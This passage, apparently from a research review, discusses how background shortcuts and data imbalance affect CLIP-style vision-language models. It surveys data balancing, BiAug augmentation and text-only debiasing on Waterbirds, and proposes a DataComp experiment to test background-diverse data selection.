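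$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times (5/9)^2 + 100 \times 5^2} = 360$$

The 1,000 weighted pictures are therefore worth about as much as 360 equally weighted ones. For an animal that almost never leaves its habitat, the loss would be much greater.

*CLIP the Bias* (2024) tested an algorithm that balances CLIP's training data across attributes of people. The researchers distinguished two problems: some groups of people appear too rarely, and some personal attributes are associated with particular labels. The second problem resembles a background shortcut, with a personal attribute in place of the background. They found balancing "impactful but insufficient" for fair behaviour in later uses of the model, and recommend combining it with changes during and after training. They also recommend balancing the data from the outset, because fine-tuning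 on balanced data removed associations less effectively.

Their results may not carry over to animals and habitats. They studied people and warn that balancing can affect tasks involving people differently from tasks such as object classification. Backgrounds are also harder to balance because captions often leave out the expected surroundings, so a rule that reads only the text would miss most snowy backgrounds. Someone would need to label the background of each image, probably with another model that might have the same shortcut.

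Another option is to create the missing combinations. *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023) introduces BiAug, which changes both the images and the captions of training pairs to separate objects from the attributes that usually accompany them, and reports that this improves the match between images and text and eliminates reporting bias. This addresses the problem more directly than filtering, which can only keep combinations that already exist. However, BiAug deals with the attributes of objects, not their surroundings, and its synthetic images could introduce new shortcuts.

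*Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) avoids the need for images by balancing text, though only after CLIP has been trained. For Waterbirds, the method has four steps:

1. Use the chat model GPT-4o to write separate descriptions of the birds and the backgrounds.
2. Combine them into full image descriptions, with equal numbers for each pairing of bird and background.
3. Fine-tune CLIP on these descriptions as stand-ins for images, training it to predict both the bird and the background.
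4. For a new photograph, find the pairing with the highest score and report only the bird.

The final step can help because the background gets a separate score. If the score of a pairing is the sum of a bird score and a background score, a forest raises "waterbird on land" and "landbird on land" equally, so it no longer favours a landbird. Labelling also takes almost no work, since the researchers know which bird and background each description contains. But the approach assumes that text can substitute for pictures, and someone has to know in advance that the background is the misleading cue.

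Xiao and colleagues' experiment with randomised backgrounds used conventional classifiers, and Zaazou and Thomas changed encoders that had already been trained, so neither tested whether selecting web image-text pairs for varied backgrounds would make a CLIP-style model rely less on background. A direct test could use DataComp's format to train the same encoder on two equally large subsets of CommonPool, one chosen by CLIP score alone and the other by CLIP score with a limit on how often each animal appears on the same background.
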